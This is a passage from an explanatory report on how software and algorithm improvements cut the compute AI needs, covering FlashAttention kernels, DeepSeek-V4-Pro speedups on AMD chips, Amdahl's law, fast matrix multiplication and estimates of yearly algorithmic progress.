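Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens in a text. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million scores, and a large model repeats the calculation in many parallel "heads" in every layer. A simple program writes all the scores to the chip's main memory, then reads them back to convert them into weights that add up to one for each token. It writes the weights to memory too, and reads them again to combine the tokens. At two bytes per number, this moves 537 million bytes for each head. The inputs and final result, each typically 128 numbers per token, take up only about 8 million bytes.

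FlashAttention avoids storing the full table of scores by working on one tile of the inputs at a time. It loads the tile into fast local memory, calculates its scores, uses them and discards them. Each weight depends on the sum over a token's whole row of scores, which isn't available until the last tile. So the kernel keeps a running sum and a running result for each row, updates both after every tile, and divides the result by the sum at the end. It also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the running totals when a larger one appears, to keep the numbers within range. Apart from rounding, the output is the same as with the full table.

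FlashAttention recalculates the scores for the second half of each training step instead of fetching them from memory. In a test on the language model GPT-2, this raised the operation count by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 billion bytes to 4.4 billion and the running time fell from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3.

New chips have repeatedly forced engineers to rewrite the kernel. FlashAttention-2 reached up to 73% of peak speed on the A100 in 2023, but only about 35% on the newer H100, because it made little use of that chip's ability to move data and multiply matrices at the same time. FlashAttention-3 reached 75% on the H100 in 2024. Nvidia's next chip, the B200, more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up the circuits for exponentials, which attention uses to calculate its weights. FlashAttention-4, published in March 2026, shifts some exponentials to other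 circuits and reaches 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's 16-bit peak. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language whose compiler handles many low-level details.

The top speed of these kernels rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2026, from 230 trillion to 1,613 trillion FLOP/s. The chips' peak speed also rose about sevenfold, so rewriting the kernels kept utilisation roughly level.

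### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X

Gains can be much larger when a new model first runs on a chip that lacks suitable kernels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available Chinese language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, came out on 24 April 2026. Within 26 days, its throughput per chip on AMD's MI355X had risen 110.5-fold, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026). The tests used a single eight-chip server, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024.

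The initial code barely worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses earlier text in a new way and applies attention to only part of it, so it needed kernels that did not yet exist for AMD's chips. The first test, on 25 April, used general PyTorch code for attention instead. Eight simultaneous users each received 2.4 tokens a second, too slow for a practical service.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison, as SemiAnalysis' measurements show. Throughput here appears to include the tokens in the prompts.

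| Comparison | Before (tokens per second per chip) | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 users on 25 April, 256 users on 21 May | 20.4 | 2,256 | 110.5 |
| Highest throughput on each of those days | 67.4 | 2,256 | 33.5 |
| 8 users on both days | 20.4 | 348 | 17 |
| Each user receives 15 tokens a second, 2 May and 21 May | 104 | 1,272 | 12 |
| 8 users, 2 May and 21 May | 116 | 348 | 3 |

With eight users on both days, throughput rose 17-fold. The remaining factor of 6.5 in the headline figure came from serving 256 users at once, which lets the chips use each parameter for more users every time they read it from memory.

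The number format also changed, from 8-bit in the first test to 4-bit in every test from 2 May onwards. That doubles the chip's peak speed and halves the size of the parameters, so by itself it could explain roughly a factor of two for a fixed number of users. It also frees memory for more users.

The fairest comparison therefore starts on 2 May and holds the speed each user receives constant. For users receiving between 10 and 20 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis puts the gain over the 19 days to 21 May at 12–14 times. Part of that gain comes from serving more users at once. At 15 tokens a second each, the server could handle about 7 users on 2 May and about 100 on 21 May. With the number of users fixed at eight, the gain was threefold.

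AMD's engineers and their collaborators made 31 performance changes to the serving software. Many fused several operations into one kernel, including one that combined two rotations of the data. Others replaced general code for attention and the model's experts with kernels written for this chip. Changing one setting improved performance by 4.7%.

After these changes, the MI355X was still about five times slower than Nvidia's B200 for users receiving between 15 and 30 tokens a second. Both servers used eight chips, 4-bit numbers and the same serving software, SGLang. The MI355X has a 12% higher specified peak speed, the same memory speed and 60% more memory, but its links to neighbouring chips are slower. SemiAnalysis attributes almost all of the gap to software. The improved speed was available only in a special AMD version of SGLang. The standard version still lacked most of the changes,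 and SemiAnalysis expected it to be about ten times slower.

### Faster training on unchanged chips

Gains in training are usually smaller, because companies have tuned the programs for years. How much FlashAttention sped up whole training runs depended on the program it was compared with. In tests by Dao and colleagues, training a medium-sized GPT-2 on eight A100s took 6.9 days with FlashAttention. That was about three times as fast as a popular general-purpose program, which took 21 days, but only 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's tuned software, which took 11.5. For the language model BERT, FlashAttention was only 15% faster than the program that had set a record in the MLPerf contest.

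The 2024 software updates that Patel and Nishball measured made the same H100 chips train the same model 1.6 times faster. If software efficiency normally triples each year, that gain equals about five months of progress.

### Amdahl's law

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of the program that uses it. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967, about computers with many processors. Let a program take one unit of time, and let a fraction p of that time go to a part that engineers make s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the improved part now takes p ÷ s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

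overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If one part of a program takes 20% of the running time and becomes three times faster, the new running time is 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 3, or 0.867, of the original. The program is then 1.15 times faster. Removing that part altogether would make the program only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times faster.

Speeding up the same part of a program again helps less each time. After the first improvement, the part takes only 7.7% of the new running time. Tripling its speed again would make the program just 1.05 times faster, so engineers are better off working on whatever now takes the most time.

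The law also limits the speedup from fusing small operations. In BERT, where matrix multiplications took 61% of the running time, removing everything else would make the program 1.64 times faster. Any further gain would have to come from the multiplications.

The formula assumes the parts run one after another. If a chip exchanges data with its neighbours while it does arithmetic, and the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange, speeding up the exchange may save no time.

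A program can become G times faster only if at least 1 − 1 ÷ G of its original running time was avoidable. For the 110.5-fold rise on the MI355X, that share is 99.1% of the chip time per token.

### Why the gains come in bursts

New chips and new model designs create inefficiency because existing software was not written for them. The H100 has features that the A100 lacks, and the fastest attention kernel for the A100 left most of the H100's speed unused. Similarly, AMD's existing software ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro's new form of attention much more slowly than the hardware allowed. In both cases, the gains came as engineers improved the software to use speed the hardware already had.

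Catching up is fastest at the start, when one missing kernel may account for most of the running time. On the MI355X, at 15 tokens a second per user, throughput grew by about 37% a day between 2 and 4 May. Growth slowed to about 26% a day over the next six days and to less than 5% a day between 10 and 21 May. Amdahl's law predicts this kind of slowdown, because each successful fix leaves a smaller share of the running time for the next fix to save.

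Individual jumps in speed are hard to forecast. The IEEE Spectrum article warns that a company may not know what performance work will bring until it has paid for much of it, and that speed-ups may be "sporadic, uneven, and unpredictable". It also notes that Google and Amazon already pursue small improvements, because even these save a lot of money across large data centres. A company about to spend months on a training run has a similar reason to tune its software beforehand. AI systems that write kernels may shorten the wait for good code on a new chip.

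Once software is well tuned, it has little room for another sudden speedup, because practical limits keep it below the hardware's stated peak. Another 1.6-fold gain, for example, would take Patel and Nishball's H100 runs from 54% utilisation to 86%, above the practical limit of about 80%.

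## Do better algorithms for standard problems bring sudden savings?

Better algorithms sometimes cut the computation a standard problem needs by a factor of thousands or more, but such sudden savings are rare and depend heavily on the size of the problem. The clearest evidence comes from exactly specified problems, such as sorting a list or factoring a number. Any correct method gives the same answer, so researchers can compare methods by counting steps.

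The savings from a better sorting algorithm grow with the length of the list. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, needs about n² ÷ 2 comparisons for a list of n items. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them, needs about n × log₂ n, where log₂ n is the number of halvings that take n down to 1. Merge sort therefore uses about 50 times fewer comparisons on 1,000 items and 25,000 times fewer on a million. No other method that works by comparing items can make a similar improvement on merge sort, because all such methods need at least about n × log₂ n comparisons in the worst case.

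### Large steps, decades apart

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 problems through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it slowed the growth of the worst-case number of steps, for example from n² to n log n. They found 163 such improvements on the original algorithms in about 80 years, an average of 1.44 per problem.

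Some of these steps were very large. One problem is to find the stretch of a list whose numbers have the largest sum. For a list of a million numbers, Ulf Grenander's algorithm was a million times faster than brute force, a gain that takes 40 years for hardware that doubles in speed every two years. Another problem is to arrange a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible on average. The obvious method takes exponential time, meaning each extra item multiplies the work. In 1971, Donald Knuth cut this to about n³ steps for n items, and Hu and Tucker cut it to n log n the same year.

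The gains were much larger for large problems:

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Problems that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Nearly half of the problems improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a faster one. These rates are averages over decades, and a typical problem went many years without improvement.

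Counting only the growth in steps could exaggerate progress if better algorithms had more overhead. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the full step counts for 65% of the problems, and the gains were nearly the same. They name matrix multiplication as an important exception. As far as they knew, nobody had implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors, because the overhead was too large.

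### Steadier progress in working software

Working programs have improved more smoothly. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found mostly incremental gains, with algorithms contributing 50–100% as much as hardware. One domain was Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. In contests on fixed hardware from 2007 to 2011, performance rose by 5–15% a year, though gains on individual problems varied widely. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, roughly half of them from hardware.

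Factoring is harder to interpret. The largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power rose 10,000-fold over the same period, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

The two surveys differ partly because they counted different things. Sherry and Thompson left out the tuning and small tricks that improve a program from one year to the next, so they recorded only large steps. Grace's measures include those small improvements and average over many test problems, which hides a large gain on any one of them.

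### The 43-million-fold speed-up

In a 2010 report, *Designing a Digital Future*, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Its best-known example, from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, used linear programming, a method for choosing the best quantities of many things at once under fixed limits. With the computers and software of 1988, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold improvement. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, or 10 doublings, and algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, or 15 doublings.

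The figures cover only the start and end of the 15 years, so they cannot show whether the algorithmic gain came all at once. A steady gain would have doubled the software's speed every year.

This problem was also far from typical. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new software on many test problems. Over about 20 years, algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for integer programming, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Hardware became about 20 times faster. These averages understate the progress, because the new software solves some problems in seconds that the old software could not solve in any reasonable time.

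Sherry and Thompson object that the council drew its general conclusion from linear programming alone. Grace found that some integer-programming software also doubled in speed each year, but warned that the field had attracted attention because it had improved so much.

### Strassen's method

Matrix multiplication matters most for effective compute, because it makes up nearly all the arithmetic in neural networks. The ordinary method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with n³ multiplications and about as many additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses fewer multiplications.

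When two n × n matrices are each split into four blocks, the ordinary way to multiply them takes eight multiplications of blocks. Strassen's method, described in *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020), takes only seven. It first adds and subtracts blocks so that a single product can be used in more than one part of the answer. For example, the product (A₁₁ + A₂₂) × (B₁₁ + B₂₂) contributes to two of the answer's four blocks. In total, the method uses 18 additions and subtractions of blocks. Applying it repeatedly to smaller blocks reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81.

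At n = 16,384, the width of the layers in Llama 3 405B, the full procedure would use 6.5 times fewer multiplications. In practice, programs apply only a few levels, because a chip multiplies large blocks far more efficiently than small ones. One level saves an eighth of the multiplications, so it can make the program at most 1.14 times faster.

Memory traffic can cancel even that saving. With 16-bit numbers, the ordinary multiplication takes about 11.1 milliseconds on an H100 running at its best achievable speed. One level of Strassen's method saves 1.4 milliseconds. But each addition reads two blocks from memory and writes one, and the 18 additions move 7.2 billion bytes, which takes 2.2 milliseconds. A simple version is therefore slower than the ordinary method at this size and becomes faster only above about n = 26,000.

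Better programs do the additions while the blocks are already in fast local memory. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a version by Huang and colleagues that needs no more main memory than the ordinary method. On Nvidia's V100 chip, with 32-bit numbers, Huang's team made multiplication up to 1.11 times faster with one level and 1.19 times faster with two. These gains were useful but small, and they came half a century after Strassen's discovery.

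Researchers are still refining fast matrix multiplication methods. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) describes a method that multiplies four-by-four blocks with 48 products instead of 64. For 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, it could cut multiplications 7.5-fold. The total operation count, which includes additions, falls by a factor of 2.6 at best, and the paper leaves speed tests to future work.

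### The exponent of 9/4

The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^3 with the ordinary method and as about n^2.81 with Strassen's. The smallest achievable power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's claim on 24 November to have proved that no method can do better.

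This was a huge jump compared with the earlier trend. Between 1990 and August 2026, researchers had lowered the exponent only from 2.3755 to 2.3712. At that rate, reaching 2.25 would have taken about another 1,000 years. Even so, Maier expects no change in practical computing.

An exponent describes growth. When n doubles, the ordinary method needs 8 times as many operations, while a method with exponent 2.25 needs about 4.8 times as many. The exponent leaves out the constant factor, the fixed number that multiplies the power of n. At n = 16,384,

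n³ ÷ n^2.25 = n^0.75 ≈ 1,450

so a method with exponent 2.25 saves operations at this size only if its constant is less than 1,450 times that of the ordinary method. If the constant were a million times larger, the new method would break even at n = 100 million. Storing just one matrix of that size in 16-bit numbers would fill the memory of 250,000 H100s.

The actual constants are far worse. OpenAI's October proof showed that a method exists but didn't construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs one that, like Strassen's, cuts matrices into a fixed grid of blocks and uses fewer block products than usual. Pass calls it "galactic", computer scientists' term for an algorithm that is faster only at absurdly large sizes. The formulas in his proof imply that it beats the ordinary method only for matrices with more than 10⁶⁰ rows, which would have more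 entries than the observable universe has atoms. A version designed for use might need far smaller matrices, but the threshold would have to fall by many orders of magnitude to be practical.

Even if someone found a version with no extra constant factor, memory would prevent a 1,450-fold speed-up on an H100. The following limits assume that the arithmetic takes no time.

| Memory use at n = 16,384 | Largest possible speed-up |
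|---|---|
| Read both matrices once and write the result once, in 16-bit numbers | 23 |
| The same in 32-bit numbers | 11.5 |
| Ten times as much traffic, in 32-bit numbers | 1.15 |

A new method might need the longer numbers because methods like Strassen's add and subtract blocks before multiplying them, which can magnify rounding errors. The sums may also need more digits than the original numbers. For example, adding two 8-bit whole numbers can give a 9-bit result, which doesn't fit the chip's fast 8-bit circuits. Ten times the traffic is also plausible, since a simple implementation of one level of Strassen's method adds 4.5 times the minimum traffic.

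The chip's design is another obstacle. An H100 gets nearly all its speed from circuits built for ordinary multiplication of small matrices. Additions outside those circuits run about 15 times slower, even when memory speed isn't the limit.

OpenAI's November proof also limits how much future methods can save. Every exact method that works for all matrices needs at least n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, whatever the matrix size n. At n = 16,384 that is 1.5 billion, compared with 4.4 trillion for the ordinary method, so no such method can cut multiplications by more than a factor of about 2,900.

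The effect on a whole AI program would be smaller still. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time when Llama 3 405B trains, so eliminating that time would make training at most 3.3 times as fast. If software efficiency triples each year, a speedup of that size equals 1.1 years of progress. Developers could gain more by redesigning models to rely more on the faster operation.

### The Fourier transform

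The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, was a large leap that worked in practice. The direct calculation takes about n² operations for n samples, while the FFT takes about n log₂ n. For 2²⁰ samples, roughly a million, the direct calculation takes about 52,000 times as many operations.

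In October 2026 OpenAI reduced the number of operations needed for both the Fourier transform and the multiplication of large whole numbers below n log n. The first savings were tiny. According to Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, the new method for whole numbers reduced the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 2⁻¹⁸². For numbers a million digits long, that would save less than one operation in 10⁵⁴, even with no extra overhead. Harvey, who helped to develop the previous best method, still considers the result an enormous theoretical advance, because experts widely believed that n log n was the limit.

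In *What AI math is like*, vitalik.eth (2026) traces the multiplication method's saving to a step that processes many small calculations together. That step saves a little computation only when there are a great many of these calculations, so the numbers being multiplied have to be huge.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform needs about n√(log n) operations and no fewer, apart from even smaller factors. At n = 2²⁰, log₂ n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the ratio to the FFT is

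20 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 4.5

Maier (2026) notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the proof gives no constant factor for the new method, does not account for memory access, and allows numbers that could cause severe rounding errors. A constant only five times that of the FFT would cancel the gain at this size.

On an AI chip, even a full 4.5-fold reduction in arithmetic might save no time. An FFT of 2²⁰ samples takes about 105 million operations in 32-bit arithmetic, which an H100's general-purpose circuits can do in about 1.6 microseconds. Reading the samples from main memory and writing the results takes at least 5 microseconds, so memory speed is already the limit.

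Using the hardware better has brought larger gains. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the FFT to suit a chip's matrix circuits. This made convolutions, which some AI models use in place of attention, up to 7.9 times faster than in PyTorch, and whole models up to 4.4 times faster. The 7.9-fold gain exceeds the 4.5-fold ratio between the two operation counts, and it came without a better exponent.

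### From theory to practice

No published test appears to show OpenAI's new matrix or Fourier method beating existing software at any size used in AI. Pass's paper contains no speed measurements, and OpenAI's Fourier paper includes no working program. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects people who come to understand the ideas behind them to find some eventually.

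Linear programming offers a precedent for such a delay. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that his ellipsoid method could solve every linear program in polynomial time, a guarantee that the standard simplex method lacked. In practice the ellipsoid method was much slower than simplex. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar published a different method that also ran in polynomial time and could compete with simplex on real problems.

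## How fast is the computing needed for a given ability falling?

According to most central estimates since 2024, the training compute needed for a given level of language ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 20 each year. The uncertainty around each estimate is wider than that range. Researchers can't count the steps an ability requires, as they can for a sorting algorithm, so they infer the saving from the models that companies happen to have trained.

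### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler way to measure this is to pick a level of ability and track the smallest training run that reaches it. A researcher lists the models at that level by release date, keeps each one that used less compute than all earlier ones, and draws a line through them. If the smallest run took 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 10²³ FLOP the next, the compute needed fell tenfold in a year.

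The other way is to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates ability to training compute, with a term that changes over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simple version:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k shows how strongly ability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the software at a given date. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same ability with less compute. The requirement falls by a factor of

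exp(Δb ÷ k)

The team combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of ability. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total on the same scale, so software contributed slightly more than half of the improvement and larger training runs contributed the rest.

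### The estimates

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving on image classification between 2012 and 2019 is equivalent to 1.7-fold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results on predicting text from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or a fall of 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

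Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the smallest training runs that reached each of several levels of ability in 2023–2025. The computing needed for a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold a year in an average that gave some levels more weight. Scher's best guess, after considering other research, is 20-fold a year.

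Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the 2024 study, reviewed these estimates in February 2026. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. The review also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
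| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 (90%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
| Scher | Smallest training runs and earlier research | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Review of the estimates, all training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

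The number of years of software progress a jump equals depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. A one-off tenfold gain equals 3.3 years of progress if efficiency doubles each year, one year if it grows tenfold each year, and seven months if it grows fiftyfold.

Other publications from 2026 also give a wide range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 2- to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. In October, Tadepalli pooled one estimate for inference with three for training and got about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

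Progress may also have sped up since researchers collected most of this data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's estimate measures growth in ability, so it doesn't translate directly into compute saved. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little to check.

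Scher's title refers to "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed for an ability that some model already has. The rate of this progress matters most to companies behind the leaders. A leading company needs to know how much more capable a model it could build with the compute it has. The two kinds of progress can happen at different rates because only followers can learn from the outputs of a better model.

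### Why the ranges are so wide

*Rosetta Stone* estimates k, which measures how much a model improves with extra compute, from only 12 models, four in each of three Llama families. The first two families imply that the compute needed for a given ability falls 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The Llama 3.1 figure is higher because its k is lower, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to software and each unit of improvement is equivalent to more compute.

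When the team estimated k from every model with a compute estimate, they got a lower rate, 2.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This approach uses more data but probably underestimates the rate. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so some of the gain from software gets counted as a gain from compute.

Following the smallest training run avoids k but depends heavily on individual models. The *Rosetta Stone* team's own check found a median of tenfold a year, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold at different levels of ability. One of Scher's levels gave about 30,000-fold. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would come to 240 million-fold a year. More likely, xAI used more compute than it needed. The method counts that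 excess as an efficiency gain because it treats the first model to reach a level as the best anyone could have done at the time.

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so many of the figures are outsiders' estimates. Errors in these estimates can make efficiency appear to improve faster than it does. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that model may look like a new efficiency record, while an overestimate usually just leaves the model out of the records that form the trend line.

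Ho and colleagues' scaling law also does not account for differences in software quality between companies at any given date. If the companies with the most compute also have the best software, the formula will attribute their whole lead to compute, overestimating the importance of compute and underestimating the rate of software progress. If companies with little compute have better software, the formula will make the opposite error. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. If that means each halving takes nine times as long, the compute needed for a given ability would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Anson Ho accepts that this may be a devastating objection to the 2024 result.

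Training for specific benchmarks can inflate all of these rates, because a model may improve more on the test than at real work. Anson Ho thinks the estimates should be only slightly lower as a result, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

The lack of data on post-training probably biases the estimates the other way. Companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it. The best-known advance is the reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that was as big an improvement on at least some tests as the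 Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

These problems make any particular number unreliable, but a fall of several-fold a year still seems likely for recent models. Anson Ho points out that different methods give similar answers, but the studies share much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A direct comparison is more persuasive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025 used about as much training compute as GPT-3 of 2020 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how much compute earlier GPT models needed to improve on that test, the compute needed for a given score fell 2–5-fold a year.

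### How much of the progress is better data?

If software efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have grown about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho doubts that the design differences between the two models could account for a gain anywhere near that large.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data is the main reason a given ability now takes less computing. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter web text much more carefully, adjust the mix of sources, pay experts to write examples, and use AI models to generate more. Much of this material targets the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, which suggests that better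 data works.

Distillation from larger models makes the saving look larger than it is, because the figures usually leave out the larger model's compute. The available data are not enough to determine by how much. *Rosetta Stone* excluded models believed to be distilled and found that the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year. Including those models lowered the figure to fivefold, but it should have raised it if distillation were the main source of the measured gains. However, companies rarely disclose how they made their training data, so the sixfold estimate probably still included some distilled models.

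Better data could also explain why the estimates from benchmarks are higher than the one from Ho and colleagues, who measured only text prediction. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes expects expert-written examples to improve benchmark scores and practical uses, but not necessarily the prediction of ordinary text.

The main alternative to better data as an explanation is that a few improvements save more compute as training runs grow. Anson Ho thinks both matter, but that better data is the stronger explanation for the most recent progress, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

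### Training GPT-2 for $73

Repeating an old result avoids some of these problems, because the cost of both runs is known. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with nanochat, a small open training program. His run took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown of that reduction.

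| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.3 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.3 |
| Faster execution | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.3 |
| Total | 600 | 2.5 |

This is a rough guess, which Byrnes chose to fit the total and did not check in detail. The hardware factor does agree with the rental prices. In 2019, $8 an hour rented Google chips with a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP/s. Karpathy paid about $3 an hour for each H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about six times as much speed per dollar. The split of the remaining factor of 100 is much less certain.

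By Byrnes's figures, algorithms and data together cut the operations needed by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. That matches Hernandez and Brown's rate for images but is far below Anson Ho's rate of tenfold a year, which would have compounded to a factor of ten million. Part of the difference may come from model size, since GPT-2 was tiny by current standards and some improvements save more computing in larger training runs. Nanochat's target also leaves out most of the tasks that recent post-training has improved.

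The saving built up unevenly. In 2024, Karpathy already reproduced GPT-2 for $672, in about 24 hours on eight H100s. Within two years, the time on the same hardware fell eightfold, although he tested quality somewhat differently each time.

### Speed contests on fixed hardware

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, entrants compete to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 in the least time on eight H100s. The model must predict unseen text with a set accuracy. The training text and hardware are fixed, so faster times cannot come from better data or newer chips.

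By 2026 the record time had fallen about 30-fold. Based on rough estimates from the contest's logs, nearly all of this came from doing fewer operations, and faster execution added a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. Changes to the model's design made the largest contribution. Systems work produced some individual records, though. Byrnes mentions a 9% gain in 2024 from installing a newer version of PyTorch.

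Faster execution probably contributed little because the starting program already had fused kernels and FlashAttention. Byrnes's larger factor of 2.5 for nanochat covers the years when engineers developed such techniques. The contribution from faster execution also depends on the contest's rules. Patel and Nishball's tests, by contrast, kept both the model and the chips fixed, so all of the 1.6-fold gain during 2024 had to come from faster execution.

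A 30-fold gain in about two years is more than fivefold a year. That rate overstates the pace of new discoveries because the starting model was close to the GPT-2 design of 2019, so entrants could add improvements that others had already found. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year.

Even that figure may be too high for other models. A 30-fold gain is well above the 12.5-fold gain Byrnes attributes to algorithms and execution together in nanochat. Entrants tune every detail for one small model and one target, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect all of their tricks to work at larger sizes. Tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed similar gains, but leading companies train models hundreds of times larger.

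### The cost of running a model

The compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability is also falling, by roughly threefold a year on the best available estimate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) derives this estimate from the prices companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025. The researchers multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They then estimated how fast the cost fell for models with the same score.

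Prices also reflect profit margins and hardware costs. To reduce the effect of margins, the team looked at open models. Any company can run these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep prices close to cost. To account for hardware, the team then divided by its yearly improvement, a factor of about 1.4.

| Benchmark | Price fall per year, all models | Open models only | Open models, after removing hardware gains (90% interval) |
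|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |

The final column includes faster execution as well as algorithmic efficiency, because prices alone cannot separate the two.

The result also depends on which models are included. The table covers only models that had a better score or a lower price than earlier ones when they appeared. Among all open models, the cost of a given GPQA score did not clearly fall once the team adjusted for hardware gains. The narrower group is still the right one for measuring what the best available software can do, because developers can ignore models that are worse and more expensive.

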